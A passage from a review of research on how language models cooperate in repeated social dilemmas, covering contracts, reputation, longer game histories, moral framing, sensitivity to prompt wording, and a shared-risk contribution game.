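Contracts had their largest advantage over repetition in the three-player Public Goods game, probably because a contract can charge the free-rider alone, while players in the repeated game punish a free-rider by refusing to contribute, which hurts everyone. But contracts need someone to enforce the payments and mediation needs a third party that everyone trusts, while repetition only needs players to expect to meet again.

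### How the models differed

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in every game but Public Goods. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it averaged 0.72 points, although always defecting guarantees at least 1. In some answers it correctly identified the dominant choice but randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

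The two Gemini versions did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous under contracts. In Public Goods it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, though its results varied widely between runs.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned more, which changed the mix of models but involved no learning by the models themselves. Without a mechanism, average cooperation fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to between 99% and 100%, because the models that failed to keep cooperation going lost their users.

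Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history yet, and extra information about the partner's past partners reduced cooperation further. A higher chance of another round also reduced cooperation under reputation, though in theory it should help. Under repetition, varying that chance between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference. Cooperation is already an equilibrium in this Prisoner's Dilemma at any chance above 1/2, so this result does not show that the models ignored the future. A chance below 1/2, such as 0.3, would have been a better test.

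The researchers ran the Stag Hunt as a comparison. Mutual cooperation paid 5 points, and the models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism. Reputation raised the average to 4.96, or 4.89 in the fuller version, while contracts raised it only to 4.33. In the four dilemmas, contracts did better than reputation. The reversal makes sense because a partner's good record can remove fear but not greed, and fear is the only reason to defect in a Stag Hunt.

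### When a longer record reduces cooperation

Liu and colleagues used the same four kinds of game as Tewolde's team but showed models up to 80 past rounds, rather than at most four. They tested Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Gemma-3-12B, two sizes of GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) and two Llama models (3.3-70B and 4-Scout-17B), each playing against copies of itself for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, they told the models that another round would follow with a high probability, such as 99%, and asked them to aim for long-term rewards and to reason before choosing.

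With no record at all, most models mostly defected. A record of one or two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, Liu and colleagues report that cooperation then declined as the record grew longer. These are some of the steepest falls:

| Cooperation rate by number of past rounds shown | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
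| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods | 75% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 89% | 50% | 62% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 51% | 45% | 20% | 10% |

The effect is less general than the title *The Memory Curse* suggests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see any history, regardless of its length. Some of the 18 declines were also small, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in the Trust Game.

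Liu and colleagues think that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and that trust is then harder to restore with a long record because the players can still see both. To see how this could work, suppose Ada and Ben each cooperate if the rounds they can see contain no defection, and otherwise toss a coin to decide. If they see only the last two rounds, they soon recover from a slip, because any two rounds of coin-tossing have a 1 in 16 chance of containing no defection. They would practically never recover if they saw the last 80.

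One experiment with the Trust Game supports this account particularly well. The researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the record's content, not its length, had reduced cooperation. When they paired two copies of the same model, one shown two rounds and the other shown 80, the copy with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout-17B.

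The models that kept cooperating also wrote more about the long term. To test whether such reasoning affects cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, which it was not trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate as much as to look ahead.

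Reasoning sometimes reduced cooperation. In the game where it did so most for Llama-3.3-70B, cooperation fell from 100% when the model answered immediately to 7% when it reasoned first. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

### Moral stories around the same games

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, gave models a moral reason to cooperate. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a two-player public goods game, each with a neutral version and three story versions. In one story, business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, competing AI companies could train on data that violated users' privacy. In the third, competing manufacturers could use a cheaper process that harmed the environment. The prompts did not tell the models what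 to aim for. The opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and in half the set-ups the simulation ended early if the model's payoff fell too low.

All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories, but the increase varied widely. The rates below are averages over both games. In the public goods game, a model's cooperation rate is the share of its money that it contributed.

| Cooperation rate | Neutral version | Moral stories |
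|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

Most models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story. Backmann and colleagues find this order notable because breaking the contract harms only the partner, while the uncooperative choices in the other two stories harm outsiders. They suggest that the models treated partners better than competitors.

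In the privacy story, two companies that respect privacy split the new users evenly. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% and the other gets 25%. The companies' joint payoff is the same in both cases, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma version the moral objection to a single violation almost entirely concerns the users, outsiders who have no payoffs in the table. Cooperation between the companies protects their customers in this story, whereas it harmed them in the case of the pricing algorithms.

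The threat of early termination lowered cooperation in every model. The models differed more in how they responded to their opponent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to defect against a constant defector in both games. DeepSeek-R1 did so in the public goods game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it defected whatever its opponent did. Every model cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, partly because it had to choose all or nothing there, whereas it could contribute part of its money in the public goods game.

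### Recognition, wording and habit

A model may cooperate for reasons other than the payoffs. It may recognise a famous game and repeat what it learned about that game in training, or it may react to details of the wording. Its training to be a helpful assistant may also have made it agreeable whatever the payoffs are.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) sets out the first of these worries. It argues that published experiments are probably in the models' training text, so a model that behaves as people did may only be reproducing the literature. Tewolde and colleagues suspect something similar because their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest of the four games and perhaps the most common in training text.

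*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes disguised versions of noughts and crosses and of Nim, a game about taking objects from piles. Models often identified the games from their rules alone. They played almost the same way with or without the disguise, which suggests that faulty memories of the familiar versions were not the main cause of their mistakes.

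A model's move can depend on how the choices are labelled or ordered. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models on five games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a bias towards a particular letter, which persisted when the researchers swapped the order of the choices. The models' estimates of what their opponent was doing barely changed, so the bias seems to arise when they turn those estimates into a move.

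Such failures are not universal. In the games Bin Tareaf could test this way, changing only the presentation had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by adding a selfish persona or a moral framing, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. Ye, Cao and colleagues (*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, 2026) kept the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs the same and told pairs of models to be strategic and maximise their payoff. Putting this description in a bulleted list instead of a paragraph reduced GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 percentage points. Changing the format changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Backmann and colleagues found that rewording their prompts changed cooperation by only about 2 points on average, but they checked just two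 models in two set-ups. One successful check is therefore weak evidence that results will hold for another model or another kind of change.

Ye and colleagues also found that moral wording raised cooperation when the payoffs stayed the same. This is not necessarily a mistake, since people may also reasonably read "exploit" as information about what a choice means, whereas reversing a list of actions adds no such information.

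Changing the payoffs is a more direct test of whether a model uses them. Bin Tareaf did this most thoroughly in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but the altered version gave the second player 40 points for rejecting, so it should have refused anything less. Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and the only one trained to reason, set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40. Qwen3-32B began to reject offers of 30 or less but still accepted 33 and 37. People tend to refuse offers below a third of the total, and the model's new threshold was close to that, which suggests that it was following a remembered result.

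A game about shared risk comes closest to showing whether models cooperate out of habit or because of the outcome. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, they lose their remaining savings with probability p. If everyone contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so contributing is better for the group only when p is above 1/2.

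Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero. Concern for the group can't explain contributing at zero risk, because the pool is then worth nothing to anyone. Removing moral language such as "must" and "disaster" did not change the pattern. Telling the models that only their own cash payoff mattered reduced most of the pointless contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

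In separate questions, several models correctly said which plan had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk. Their contributions stayed much the same, so misunderstanding the game does not fully explain their behavior. Huynh and colleagues call this behavior a default and make no claim about its cause. Training to be helpful could produce it, and so could hints in the prompt. Deleting the phrases that suggested an equal split would test only the second explanation. Running the game on the same model before and after its training as an assistant would be more informative.

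*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma detected a change in their opponent's strategy within a few rounds and adjusted their own. In the shared-risk game, however, no model consistently found the best response to partners with fixed strategies. When the other five players always contributed nothing, the target was out of reach and any contribution was wasted, but every model still contributed at least once.

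### Longer tasks with other agents

There is little evidence on whether a model's choices in a matrix game predict how it will treat other agents in longer, realistic work, such as sharing a computing budget or maintaining software together. Tewolde and colleagues leave even sequential social dilemmas to future research. The studies above compare behaviour across games, and often find that it changes from one game to another. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 80 past rounds in view, but cooperated only 4% of the time in Public Goods.

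The closest evidence comes from the river and orchard worlds of *OpenSocialJax*, where Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river for a mixed group but stopped leaving apples to grow back. A single cooperation rate could not have predicted both behaviors. These worlds are still games with points, and *OpenSocialJax* does not compare the results with the same models' choices in a payoff table.

Success among copies of one model is also a poor predictor of success in mixed groups. Huynh and colleagues had different models play the shared-risk game together and found that one model's failure to contribute in the last round could make the whole group miss its target. A group could still reach the target only if it had contributed more than its share in earlier rounds.

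Researchers could test this directly by measuring the same models in matrix games and in long tasks, then comparing their rankings. Haesevoets and colleagues did something similar with 178 people and found only weak correlations between behaviour in the games and helpfulness. With six models, as in *CoopEval*, a correlation would have to exceed about .81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so researchers would need many more models, or repeated measurements of how each model's behaviour changes with the task.
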